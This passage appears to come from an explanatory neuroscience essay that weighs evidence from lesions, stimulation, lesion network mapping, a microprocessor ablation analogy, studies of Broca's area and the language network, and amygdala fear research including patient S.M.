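In animals, researchers can avoid slow compensation by silencing a region briefly. A drug injected into the tissue works within minutes, and light can silence genetically modified neurons within milliseconds. Researchers can also compare the same animal's performance with and without the region silenced, which removes the individual differences that complicate patient studies.

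But sudden silencing can exaggerate a region's importance. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Timothy Otchy, Steffen Wolff and colleagues silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned to press a lever in a precise rhythm, which badly disrupted the skill. Rats that had permanently lost the same area could perform the skill again after recovering. Silencing Nif, a small cluster of neurons in songbirds, also badly disrupted their song, but birds with Nif destroyed recovered their song within days.

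Otchy's team traced the birds' problem to HVC, a song-control area that receives signals from Nif. Activity in HVC became abnormal when this input stopped abruptly, then returned towards normal over the same few days as the song did, probably because neurons adjust their own excitability when their input changes. HVC could evidently support the song without Nif, but not in the first hours after losing its input.

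An impairment after sudden silencing shows that other regions currently rely on the silenced one, though perhaps only for steady background input. If behaviour survives a lasting lesion, the brain can manage without the region but may have reorganised to do so. The clearest evidence that a region is not needed for a behaviour is that suddenly silencing it leaves the behaviour unchanged, as long as the researchers confirm that the neurons stopped firing. Even then, a second region that was already doing the same job could hide the loss.

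### Stimulation in awake patients

Surgeons who remove tumours near important areas often wake the patient during the operation, which is possible because operating on the brain itself causes no pain. In the operations that Nave and colleagues describe, the surgeon touched the brain with a probe whose two tips were 5 millimetres apart and delivered 60 electrical pulses a second at 1.5 to 3.5 milliamps. Meanwhile, the patient moved, named things or did other tasks. If the patient repeatedly failed at a task when the surgeon stimulated a particular spot, the surgeon left that tissue in place.

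Martín-Fernández, Caballero-Estebaranz and colleagues (2025), in *Where are higher-order cognitive functions?*, describe such an operation on a 66-year-old lawyer with a glioma in the right parietal lobe. Stimulating the touch cortex caused tingling in the left side of her face and mouth. The arm was represented further up, as expected from the map of the body. Stimulating part of the premotor cortex at 2 milliamps stopped her counting aloud. Stimulating two spots in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the parietal lobe, left her unable to tell what emotion a pair of eyes expressed. Stimulating another spot nearby made her mark the middle of a line 15 millimetres too far to the right. The team checked each spot three times, never twice in a row.

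They think the points that produce sensation belong to a local map, and that the team can assign each one its function. But they think recognising an emotion depends on several large networks whose interactions keep changing, so the current disrupts a critical point in a network without showing where the function is. They call this the paradox of non-locality. They say nobody has yet confirmed their account by measuring how the current affects network activity.

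There are simpler reasons why movement maps more sharply. The motor cortex has a short path to the muscles, so even a crude pulse can produce a visible twitch in one body part. Such a pulse is unlikely to produce a correct judgement about a face, so for higher cognition the surgeon can usually only interrupt a task. A patient may then fail to read an emotion because she did not see the picture properly, lost attention or could not find the word. The lawyer already had mild to moderate difficulty with this test before surgery. Repetition makes a chance error at those two spots unlikely, but the test cannot distinguish between the possible causes of an error that stimulation did produce.

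Time also limits how finely surgeons can map cognition. Patients tire after about an hour and a half, and surgeons test mainly around the tumour. A map may look blurred partly because surgeons ran too few tests at too few spots, even if the function is well localised. Current can also travel along axons and affect distant regions, so stimulation may have widespread effects even where the map shows a sharp border on the cortex.

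### Lesion network mapping

Lesions in quite different places can cause the same symptom. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced a method for finding out whether such lesions all belong to one brain network. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* applied it to 61 lesions. Its main steps, with the kind of comparison that usually follows, are:

1. Trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain.
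2. In a resting scan of a healthy person, correlate the average signal at the lesion's location with the signal at every other voxel. Repeat this for 1,000 healthy people.
3. For each lesion, mark the voxels where the correlation across those people passes a strict threshold.
4. Overlay the marked maps and count how many lesions are connected to each voxel.
5. Keep the voxels connected to most of the lesions, for example at least 75 per cent.
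6. Compare the result with lesions that cause other symptoms, to find connections specific to this one.

The method uses a normative connectome, the average pattern of correlated activity in healthy people, to estimate what each damaged area was connected to before the injury. It does not measure connections in the patients.

In December 2024 Martijn van den Heuvel, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, noticed that a network published for psychosis looked much like those for addiction and depression. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* recounts that he then found the same map in papers on migraine, insomnia and vertigo. The insula, the anterior cingulate and the frontal cortex were prominent each time. He and his colleagues published a critique of the mapping method in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2026. When they put made-up lesions in random places, the method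 produced essentially the same network. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on the method. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) attributes the resemblance to repeated sampling of one standard map of connections.

A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Let p(u) be the share of a symptom's lesions at location u, and c(u, v) the strength of the connection between u and v in the normative connectome. The average map at v is

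M(v) = Σᵤ p(u) × c(u, v)

If the lesions are spread evenly, p(u) is the same everywhere, and M(v) is v's average connection to the whole brain. The map then shows the brain's best-connected regions, or hubs, whatever the symptom. Thresholds do not remove this bias. A hub connected to 80 per cent of possible lesion sites will usually pass a 75 per cent threshold even if the lesions are random, while a region connected to 30 per cent of them almost never will.

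Shan Siddiqi and Fox, who both use the method at Harvard, replied in February. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Siddiqi said van den Heuvel's team had left out the specificity tests his own group uses to deal with this overlap. He and Fox reanalysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the networks do differ between conditions. Van den Heuvel answered that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from the same connectome.

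For two symptoms A and B, the specificity test examines

M_A(v) − M_B(v) = Σᵤ [p_A(u) − p_B(u)] × c(u, v)

A hub's general advantage cancels out here, and a difference can remain if the two sets of lesions are in different places. So the method need not return the same network for every condition, at least when researchers include this step. But c(u, v) is the same for both symptoms, so everything specific to a symptom comes from where its lesions are. As with the cortex and the retina, the network map cannot contain more information about the symptom than the lesion locations do, but it may put that information in a more useful form.

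A useful test of network maps is therefore whether they predict symptoms in new patients better than lesion locations do. Boes told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds some improvement. A 2020 study found that the method could not successfully predict stroke patients' deficits, though the method's supporters dispute how the study used it. Fox considers benefit to patients the most important test. Such benefit would justify a treatment but would not confirm the map behind it, because stimulating a hub might help people with many different conditions.

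Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried to correct the bias with a null model. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only voxels where the real lesions were connected more consistently than the random ones. Lesions that caused visual problems mapped to the visual cortex and its relay in the thalamus. Those that caused amnesia mapped to areas including the hippocampus, and those that caused stuttering mapped to the putamen, a deep structure involved in movement. No voxels remained for migraine, for 100 synthetic lesions or for a mix of 100 lesions from ten conditions.

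The results for synthetic and mixed lesions show that the null model removes the false hubs. The migraine result is less informative because it came from only 11 sites with reduced grey matter. Passing the test also shows only that the lesions are not in random places. Lesions that impair vision are often in the visual system itself, so ordinary lesion-symptom mapping could give much the same answer. Cui and colleagues also tried the procedure on fMRI activations, where the right answer is clearer. It identified the language network from the results of 155 language experiments, which suggests that the corrected method can recover a known network.

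Studies since June 2026 have continued to use the method, with more controls. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 networks with those from 97 other lesions and with randomly generated ones. *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit* used a null model similar to Cui's and did not treat similarity between whole maps as evidence. *Neuroanatomical correlates of stroke-related dizziness and vertigo* acknowledges that its maps may look alike partly because a few large patterns dominate resting activity. Lesions in different places can therefore produce similar networks.

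None of these corrections shows which part of a network causes the symptom. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) adds that a doctor cannot tell from correlations whether to excite or inhibit a target. He proposes using the maps to choose candidate circuits, then changing the activity of particular regions, cell types and connections in animals before testing a treatment in patients.

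### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

When researchers infer a brain region's function from a patient's injury, they have no known answer to check against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time, much as researchers now ablate units in artificial neural networks, and checked whether each game would still start.

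Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The most interesting of the rest stopped one game when removed and left the other two running. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supported. A fourth game might need the same operation. The chip has no parts for particular games, but if we saw the same pattern in a brain, we might label these the Donkey Kong transistors and the Space Invaders transistors and point to a double dissociation between them.

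The experiment correctly showed that those transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong to start. But a part can be necessary for a function without computing it, and the two are especially easy to confuse when the damage affects only one of the tasks someone thought to test.

Defenders of lesion studies answer that a competent neuropsychologist would not use whole games as tasks, because games differ in many ways. Tests matched in everything but a single operation, such as addition, would have come closer to identifying the transistors' roles. This is a good reply, but designing such tests requires some idea of which operations to look for, and nobody has a list of the brain's operations like the one the chip's engineers had.

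Another reply is that the chip is a poor model of a brain. One processor runs every program, whereas brains have areas with different cells and connections, and often lose many neurons without failing completely. A single transistor may also be too small a unit to compare, since lesion studies usually concern whole regions. These differences make it more plausible that brain damage reveals specialised parts, but they do not justify the inference by themselves, because the lesion study was supposed to find out whether a cognitive function has its own part.

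Few neuroscientists would rely on one kind of evidence. Siddiqi (2022), a review of causal brain mapping that Kording also co-authored, discusses the criteria epidemiologists used to link smoking to lung cancer. These include whether the effect is specific, whether others can reproduce it and whether a larger dose has a larger effect. A supposed Donkey Kong transistor would meet the reproducibility criterion, since the game would fail every time the transistor was disabled, but it would not meet the specificity criterion once someone tested enough other games.

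## Broca's area and language

Speech is the most famous function to be inferred from brain damage, and the inference began with two patients. The first, Leborgne, could say only one syllable, "tan". Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) report in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* that he could still move his mouth and make sounds other than speech. After Leborgne died in 1861, Broca found damage in the third convolution of his left frontal lobe, a ridge now called the left inferior frontal gyrus. A second patient, Lelong, had also lost his speech and had damage in the same ridge. Broca concluded that the ability to articulate speech depends on this part of the brain, particularly its back half.

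Broca expected the two brains to interest later researchers, so he preserved them whole and described only the damage he could see from outside. In 2007 Nina Dronkers and colleagues scanned both with MRI. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) explain in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome* that the damage extended well below the surface, into several deep structures and the white matter (bundles of axons) under Broca's area. Either man could have lost his speech because of the damaged cortex, the damaged white matter or both.

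Researchers also disagree about which part of the cortex the name refers to. Most mean Brodmann areas 44 and 45, which make up the back half of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Bulut (2023), in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing*, also includes the pars orbitalis, which is further forward. In their 2024 review, Fedorenko and colleagues use the name only for an area that they identify in each person with a localiser, for example by comparing brain activity when the person repeats made-up words with activity during other mouth movements. Even researchers who agree on areas 44 and 45 usually estimate their position from an atlas.

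### The cortex or the fibres beneath it?

Strokes seldom damage Broca's area alone, because the artery that supplies it also supplies neighbouring areas. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues therefore looked for a large group of patients whose damage varied enough to separate the effects of damage to Broca's area from those of damage to its neighbours. They chose 134 right-handed English speakers whose strokes had mainly damaged the left frontal lobe and had spared the speech areas further back. At least three months had passed since each stroke, and more than six months in 92 per cent of cases. Each person spent a minute describing a picture of a complex scene aloud. Their score was the number of appropriate words minus the number of wrong ones, plus ratings for grammar, variety of sentence structure and speed. The researchers converted the scores to a standard scale, on which 60 or less counted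 as impaired.

The team used the brain scans to calculate how much each person had lost of nine structures that earlier research had linked to speech. These included areas 44 and 45, the motor cortex for the face and tongue, part of the insula, and three fibre tracts. One tract, the anterior segment of the arcuate fasciculus, connects the frontal cortex around Broca's area with regions further back.

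When the regression included only areas 44 and 45, damage to area 44 predicted worse speech, as Broca would have expected. Area 45 did not improve the prediction, so the team replaced it with the other seven structures. They also controlled for age, time since the stroke, total damage and the score on a test of understanding pictures. Damage to area 44 then no longer predicted worse speech (p = 0.57), and only damage near the anterior arcuate fasciculus did (p = 0.008).

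A simpler calculation, with just area 44 and the tract, shows where the old association came from. Let c be the change in speech score that goes with one standard deviation more damage to area 44, and a the extra tract damage that goes with it. Let b be the change in score that goes with tract damage among people with equal damage to area 44. The part left over for area 44 itself is c′:

c = c′ + a × b

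−0.44 = −0.09 + 0.63 × (−0.55)

About 79 per cent of the apparent effect of damage to area 44 therefore comes from the tract damage that accompanies it, and the remaining −0.09 is not statistically significant. For area 45 the share is 97 per cent. A non-significant result can mean too little data, so the team also directly compared the hypotheses of an effect and no effect. With the other factors controlled, the evidence favoured no effect of area 44 by more than eight to one, and an effect of the tract by more than four to one.

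They then compared small groups with different patterns of damage, matched for the total amount of tissue lost. Seven people who had lost more than 20 per cent of area 44 but less than 20 per cent of the tract scored 62.9 on average, within the normal range. Seven with the reverse pattern averaged 55.4. Eight with damage to both averaged 55.5, no worse than those with tract damage alone.

Destroying Broca's area did less harm than cutting the tract, which suggests that cutting the tract does more than isolate Broca's area.

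The groups were very small, and everyone with damage to Broca's area also had damage to at least one neighbouring region. The location of the critical fibres is also uncertain, because damage to the anterior segment of the arcuate fasciculus correlated at 0.92 with damage to the adjacent long segment, and other tracts cross there too. Measuring damage as a percentage of an area also doesn't show which part was lost. If speech needed only a small part of area 44, two people could lose the same percentage of the area but only one of them lose that part.

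The study also provides little evidence about what Broca's area does in a healthy brain, because other regions may take over its work in the weeks after a stroke. An earlier study found that poor blood flow to Broca's area was associated with speech problems in the first 48 hours after a stroke but not after six months, though it did not control for nearby damage. If other regions take over, they may need the same fibres to communicate, which would explain why damage to the fibres does lasting harm. Alternatively, areas 44 and 45 may matter more in difficult laboratory tasks with sounds and meanings than in describing a picture.

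### The neurosurgeons' letters

Two groups of neurosurgeons wrote to the journal about these results, and Lorca-Puls, Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues (2021) answered both in *Reply*. Emmanuel Mandonnet and Hugues Duffau objected that surgery had already refuted the old view. In a 2007 study, for instance, patients had only temporary trouble speaking after surgeons removed gliomas together with Broca's area. *Reply* grants that losing Broca's area is not enough to cause lasting problems. But most researchers by then believed that losing it caused lasting problems when there was also damage nearby, and the surgical cases did not test that. The patients' brains may also have reorganised while the gliomas grew, whereas a stroke damages the brain suddenly.

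In the other letter, Zhao and colleagues reported electrically stimulating the brains of 18 glioma patients. Stimulating the frontal end of the anterior arcuate segment stopped speech more consistently than stimulating the end of the long segment. Zhao's team concluded that they had found the speech production area. Lorca-Puls and colleagues welcomed the attempt to separate the two segments but rejected the conclusion, arguing that no such area exists because speech comes from several regions working together. Their own data support this only in part. The data show that lasting problems can occur with Broca's area largely intact, and that people with damage to it can speak normally. But a study restricted to frontal strokes cannot show how speech production is divided among the other regions.

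The 2024 review by Fedorenko and colleagues is much more favourable to Broca's view. It cites research by Argye Hillis and colleagues, who found that trouble articulating words was associated with damage to the back of the left inferior frontal gyrus. Dronkers had previously attributed the problem to damage in part of the insula, because every patient she studied with it had damage there. Hillis's team pointed out that strokes in the middle cerebral artery often damage the insula anyway, so researchers also need to check how many people with insular damage have the problem. They found no association between the two. Their own result also calls for caution, because fibre damage could explain the association with Broca's area.

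Better evidence comes from surgery in which Michael Long and colleagues temporarily disrupted parts of the cortex. Disrupting Broca's area slowed speech, while disrupting the motor cortex slurred it. This supports a role for Broca's area in planning speech movements. It is also compatible with the stroke results, because people may recover an ability within a year of losing an area it normally depends on.

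### Two parts side by side

Even if a lesion removed exactly areas 44 and 45, its effects would be hard to interpret, because these areas contain tissue with quite different functions. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) scanned 40 people while they read either a sentence or a list of made-up words and then said whether a particular item had appeared in it. Sentences contain more language, but made-up words are harder to remember, so the team marked the voxels within each person's areas 44 and 45 that responded more to sentences and, separately, those that responded more to made-up words.

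They then tested both sets on other tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. Between 13 and 16 people did each task. The table gives the extra response to the hard version, as a percentage change in signal.

| Task | Sentence voxels, area 45 | Sentence voxels, area 44 | Made-up-word voxels, area 45 | Made-up-word voxels, area 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
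| Remembering locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Stroop task (overriding a habitual response) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The voxels that preferred made-up words belong to the multiple-demand network, which spans frontal and parietal areas. Their activity increased with difficulty, and the increase was statistically significant for every task except digits (0.11). The voxels that preferred sentences belong to the language network, the frontal and temporal areas that respond to language in any modality. In area 45, their activity did not change with difficulty. In area 44, they were less selective, with increases for digits and the Stroop task almost as large as their preference for sentences (0.32).

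At least 90 per cent of people had both a language part and a multiple-demand part. The language part typically had multiple-demand tissue in front of it and behind it. Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, concluded that researchers should restate claims about Broca's area as claims about these components. The presence of two parts would help explain why theories of the area had ranged from grammar to working memory and cognitive control, each with scans to support it.

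Averaging scans across people hides the division, because the positions of the two networks vary from person to person. Suppose that at one point on the standard brain, half the volunteers have language tissue and the other half have multiple-demand tissue. The language tissue has a response of 1 to sentences and 0 to hard sums, and the multiple-demand tissue has the opposite. The average response is 0.5 for both tasks, so the point seems to serve language and arithmetic equally, although no volunteer has tissue there that responds to both.

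Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, measured how much researchers underestimate a region's selectivity for language when they ignore individual differences. In the back part of the left superior temporal gyrus, they compared the response to sentences with the response to a hard spatial memory task. The difference was 1.39 when averaged over the whole anatomical region and 2.80 in the tenth of the region that responded most to language in each person. They selected that tenth and measured its response to sentences using separate data, so selection cannot explain the increase.

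Individual brains can also contain patches that the average map lacks. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) describes language patches in 4 of 10 people, within frontal cortex that group maps assign to a control network. These patches responded to language and not to a spatial memory task, while the tissue next to them showed the opposite pattern. The other six people had no comparable patches there.

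### The case for a language network

A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature, such as a chemical element, rather than one people adopt for convenience. Fedorenko had denied that Broca's area is a natural kind, but in 2024 she, Ivanova and Regev argued that the language network is one. The network is a set of areas, each of which may contribute to the same work.

A few minutes of scanning can locate the language network in one person, and the map stays much the same when that person is scanned again years later. The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, in many different languages. It is also active when people produce sentences, by speaking or typing, which contradicts the classic division between a frontal area for speaking and a temporal area for understanding.

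The language network is also selective. It responded at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the non-linguistic tasks tested, which included music, arithmetic and looking at faces. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics, reason and work out what others are thinking. So the language areas cannot be essential for those abilities, even if scans of healthy people show some activity there.

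Fedorenko and colleagues found little division of labour within the language network. All five main areas respond more to sentences than to unconnected words, and more to real words than to made-up ones. When people read 1,000 sentences, those that produced a strong response in one area tended to do so in the others, with an average correlation of 0.67. No area seems to handle only grammar or only word meaning. Recordings from inside the skull show groups of neurons that track different lengths of text, from one word to several, but these groups are scattered through the network instead of each having its own area.

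Activity in these areas also rises and falls together when people are not doing a language task, so researchers can find the network from correlated activity alone. People usually recover fairly quickly from damage to a small part of the network, which suggests some redundancy and fits the mild long-term outcome after damage to Broca's area. Damage to the back of the temporal lobe, however, tends to have worse effects.

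Fedorenko and colleagues attribute only some of what people call language to the language network. The network responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a coherent story, so following a story must depend on other systems. They also place the areas that recognise speech sounds and plan speech movements outside the network, because these areas respond as strongly to made-up words as to meaningful sentences. On this account, the area for articulation, which they call Broca's area, lies outside the language network but next to one of its frontal areas.

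They have changed the network's membership in response to evidence. They originally included an area in the angular gyrus because it responds more to sentences than to made-up words. They later removed it because it also responded strongly to meaningful pictures, was not sensitive to grammatical complexity and was less closely connected to the rest of the network.

### Is language everywhere in the brain?

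Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, reject this account. They think the network would obviously not understand language if it were cut out, kept alive in a vat and fed text. They also call the localiser circular, because researchers use it to define the network by its response to language and then test the same areas for selectivity. They argue that the network appears only because researchers average over thousands of voxels and many kinds of linguistic material. When researchers look at particular kinds separately, such as different grammatical forms, they find activity across the whole brain. On their view, the language areas are hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions. They add that reading isolated sentences in a scanner hardly resembles conversation. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply in the same journal.

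The vat thought experiment does little to weaken the 2024 account, which already attributes perception, reasoning and following a story to other systems. Nobody in the dispute thinks that the language network could hold a conversation on its own.

Using a language task to locate language areas is mostly not circular, because a preference for sentences over made-up words does not guarantee a weak response to music or sums. The angular gyrus, for example, has that preference but does not respond weakly to those other tasks. Reporting the preference for sentences from the same data that selected the voxels would be circular, but the researchers use separate data for that. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (2025) avoided the problem altogether by drawing the network's borders from correlated activity in each person, without any language task. The resulting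 network responded to both reading and listening. In a study of more than a thousand people, Cory Shain and Fedorenko also set out to find the network without deciding beforehand what language is, as Shain explains in Nautilus' *We may have finally identified the brain's language network*.

The localiser misses any process that sentences and made-up words engage equally, even if language depends on that process. It can therefore help show that certain areas are selective for language, but not that language needs only those areas.

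Wolna and colleagues searched the brains of 772 people for language-selective tissue. Outside the main language areas and their counterparts on the right, they found 17 areas that responded to both written and spoken language. Fourteen of these responded more to language than to a hard spatial memory task. They included parts of the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the middle of the frontal lobes, so the language network is more widespread than in the standard picture. But the language-responsive voxels in the selective areas of the cortex and cerebellum took up only about 3.5 per cent of the brain's grey matter, on average.

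That figure depends on the significance threshold, but the team got a similar volume by taking the top tenth of voxels in each area, and found that selectivity fell steeply beyond that. However, the test of selectivity used only one non-linguistic task, which made it rather easy to pass, and even the amygdala passed. Wolna and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new areas may respond just as much to music, gestures or meaningful pictures.

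They also argue that a region is not a language region just because language can activate it. A horror story may activate the amygdala, and a description of a face may activate areas for seeing faces, but things other than language can activate these regions too. This is a good reason to distinguish understanding a sentence from reacting to what it describes. But it does not fully answer the averaging objection, because the study still averaged over all kinds of sentences. If two grammatical forms drew on different outlying regions, each region might contribute too little to the average to appear on the map.

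*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) compared six ways of reading sentences and made-up words, from passive reading to answering questions about meaning. In 52 people, the same voxels responded more strongly to sentences than to made-up words in all six. The multiple-demand network responded to both kinds of material whenever people had a task to do, which may explain some reports of language processing in unexpected brain regions. These reading tasks differ greatly from conversation, where people also watch faces, plan replies and take turns.

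Drijvers, Small and Skipper expect that studies with natural conversation and less averaging will find language throughout the brain. Widespread activity would not settle the dispute, since both sides already expect it. To settle it, the three researchers would need to find regions outside the language network that respond to particular words or sentence forms but not to the same content in pictures, and show that damage to those regions impairs the corresponding part of language.

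## The amygdala and fear

The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, so its name, like that of Broca's area, covers several structures. Its basolateral group, which includes the lateral and basal nuclei, consists mostly of neurons that excite others, as the cortex does. The central nucleus consists mostly of inhibitory neurons, like the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018), in *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, trace these differences to the nuclei's partly cortical and partly striatal origins. They add that the basolateral group is far more developed in humans than in rodents, which is a reason for care when applying results from rats to people.

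The nuclei also have different connections. Most signals from the senses arrive at the lateral nucleus, while the central nucleus sends signals to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control reflexes, heart rate and stress hormones.

### How a rat learns to fear a tone

In threat conditioning, which many papers call fear conditioning, an animal hears a harmless tone just before a mild electric shock. After a few pairings it freezes when it hears the tone alone. The standard account of the circuit runs as follows:

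1. Signals about the tone reach the lateral nucleus from the thalamus and the auditory cortex. Before training, these synapses are too weak to set off a defence.
2. Signals about the shock reach some of the same neurons and make them fire strongly.
3. Synapses that were carrying the tone signal at that moment become stronger. This lasting increase is long-term potentiation (LTP).
4. The tone can now excite these neurons by itself, and they pass the signal to the central nucleus, directly or through the basal nucleus.
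5. In the outer part of the central nucleus, one group of inhibitory neurons silences a second group, which normally restrains the output neurons.
6. The output neurons, now free to fire, act on the midbrain to produce freezing and on other structures to change heart rate and breathing.

In its review of the circuit, *PTEN in somatostatin neurons regulates fear and anxiety and is required for inhibitory synaptic connectivity within central amygdala* adds that the first inhibitory group also projects directly to the midbrain, and that learning changes synapses in the central nucleus too.

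Lesion studies support the idea that both ends of this chain are important. *From circuits to behaviour in the amygdala* cites a 2001 study by Karim Nader and colleagues, in which damage to the lateral or central nucleus prevented rats from learning about the tone, but damage to the other nuclei did not. However, lesions cannot show whether the strengthened synapses hold the memory.

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, tested this by changing the synapses directly. They made the axons that run from auditory areas to the lateral nucleus sensitive to light, then used flashes inside the brain instead of a tone. Twelve rats received flashes paired with shocks. Afterwards, the flashes made them press a lever for rewards much less often, a standard sign that a rat expects a shock.

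The team then delivered 900 flashes at one per second, a pattern that weakens synapses. The next day the rats ignored the test flashes. The team then gave five fast bursts of 100 flashes, which strengthen synapses, and the reaction returned a day later. The team removed and restored it once more in the same animals. The bursts had no such effect in rats that had never received flashes and shocks together, so they were restoring something the rats had learned rather than simply frightening them.

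This is much better evidence than a lesion, because the team both weakened and strengthened one set of synapses, and behaviour changed accordingly. But the researchers had chosen the pathway through which the memory was formed. With a real tone the effect was weaker, though weakening the synapses straight after training still reduced the rats' reaction. In mice, *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that weakening the synapses a day after training reduced freezing to the tone for up to 14 days. The mice still feared the place where they had been trained, so the treatment had not removed fear in general.

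Nabavi and colleagues also found a limit to this explanation when they studied extinction, in which rats gradually stop reacting to a tone that no longer brings a shock. Strengthening the synapses after extinction did not bring the reaction back, so the rats had probably learned something new that suppressed it, and extinction was not just a weakening of the original synapses.

A shock can produce fear learning through the central nucleus as well as the lateral nucleus. *Optogenetic dissection of amygdala functioning* describes an experiment in which Johansen and colleagues used light to excite neurons in the lateral nucleus in place of the shock. The animals learned to freeze at the tone, but considerably less than after real shocks. *The lateral parabrachial nucleus is actively involved in the acquisition of fear memory in mice* reports that exciting a pathway from the brainstem directly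 to the central nucleus could also replace the shock.

### Which cells, and which defence?

Each memory seems to involve only some of the neurons in the lateral nucleus. Abatis, Perin and colleagues (2024) put the share at 10 to 30 per cent in *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons in the rat lateral amygdala*. They labelled the neurons that were active when rats remembered a shock, then measured connections between neurons in slices of tissue. Labelled neurons connected to one another in 7.2 per cent of tested cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for unlabelled neurons. The connections between labelled neurons were also about seven times as strong.

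The team found that a procedure that normally strengthens synapses had no further effect on connections between labelled neurons, though it still worked on the others. This suggests that learning had already strengthened the connections between labelled neurons, rather than that strongly connected neurons were more likely to join the memory in the first place. These comparisons used only four to seven connections per group, but they suggest that the memory belongs to a scattered set of cells and not to a continuous piece of the nucleus.

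The basal nucleus is harder to fit into the standard account. Tipps, Marron Fernandez de Velasco and colleagues (2018), in *Inhibition of Pyramidal Neurons in the Basal Amygdala Promotes Fear Learning*, found that suppressing the nucleus's inhibitory neurons impaired learning in mice, while suppressing its main excitatory neurons did not.

Terburg and colleagues even made rats freeze more by suppressing basolateral neurons. The rats had learned to escape a shock by moving to another compartment when they heard a warning. When the shock was close but avoidable, seven rats with suppressed neurons escaped less and froze more than six controls. Suppression did not change freezing when the shock was unavoidable. The researchers think that the basolateral nuclei can act through the central nucleus to inhibit freezing when escape would work better.

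The researchers found a partial parallel in five South Africans with damage to the basolateral nuclei on both sides and an apparently intact central nucleus. A sudden noise makes people blink harder when they expect a shock. In 14 healthy people, this effect was smaller when they had a chance of escaping, but in the five patients it was equally large whether or not escape was possible. If the basolateral amygdala were simply the part that produces fear, we would expect weaker reactions in both species.

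### S.M. and the carbon dioxide experiment

S.M., an American woman, has extensive damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain from Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. She has normal intelligence, language and memory. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her. S.M. had often told them that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for over three minutes and asked 15 times to touch a larger, more dangerous one. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She rated it 0 throughout a visit to a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, and poked one of them in the head.

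She also felt little or no fear during ten frightening film clips, though she said that most people would find them scary. Other clips amused, saddened or disgusted her as expected. In the past, people had threatened her with a knife and a gun, and police reports support her account. She remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid.

For three months, S.M. rated her emotions whenever a handheld computer prompted her, at random times. Across 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave the lowest score to "afraid", "scared", "fearful" and "nervous". She did the same for "guilty" and "ashamed", which fits less well with the team's conclusion that her deficit is specific to fear. The team had no such ratings from healthy people, who may also report little fear on an ordinary day.

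*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports that S.M. did panic when she breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. According to Science News' *Nothing to fear but suffocation*, she gasped, waved her hand frantically and cried for help 14 seconds after inhaling. Two other women with amygdala damage, the identical twins A.M. and B.G., also panicked. All three described the feeling as new to them, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked. Just before inhaling the gas, many of the volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up in anticipation, but the patients showed no such response.

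The university's account suggests that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic. The numbers are thin support for this. If the six people who panicked had been a random selection of the 15 tested, the chance of their including all three patients would be

(6/15) × (5/14) × (4/13) ≈ 0.044

or about 1 in 23. The difference did not clearly recur when Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, gave the twins a drug that acts on the body like adrenaline. Both became anxious, but only B.G. panicked, compared with 4 of 15 healthy women. A.M. felt her heart pounding but no breathlessness, which may be why she did not panic.

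### What the patients show about necessity

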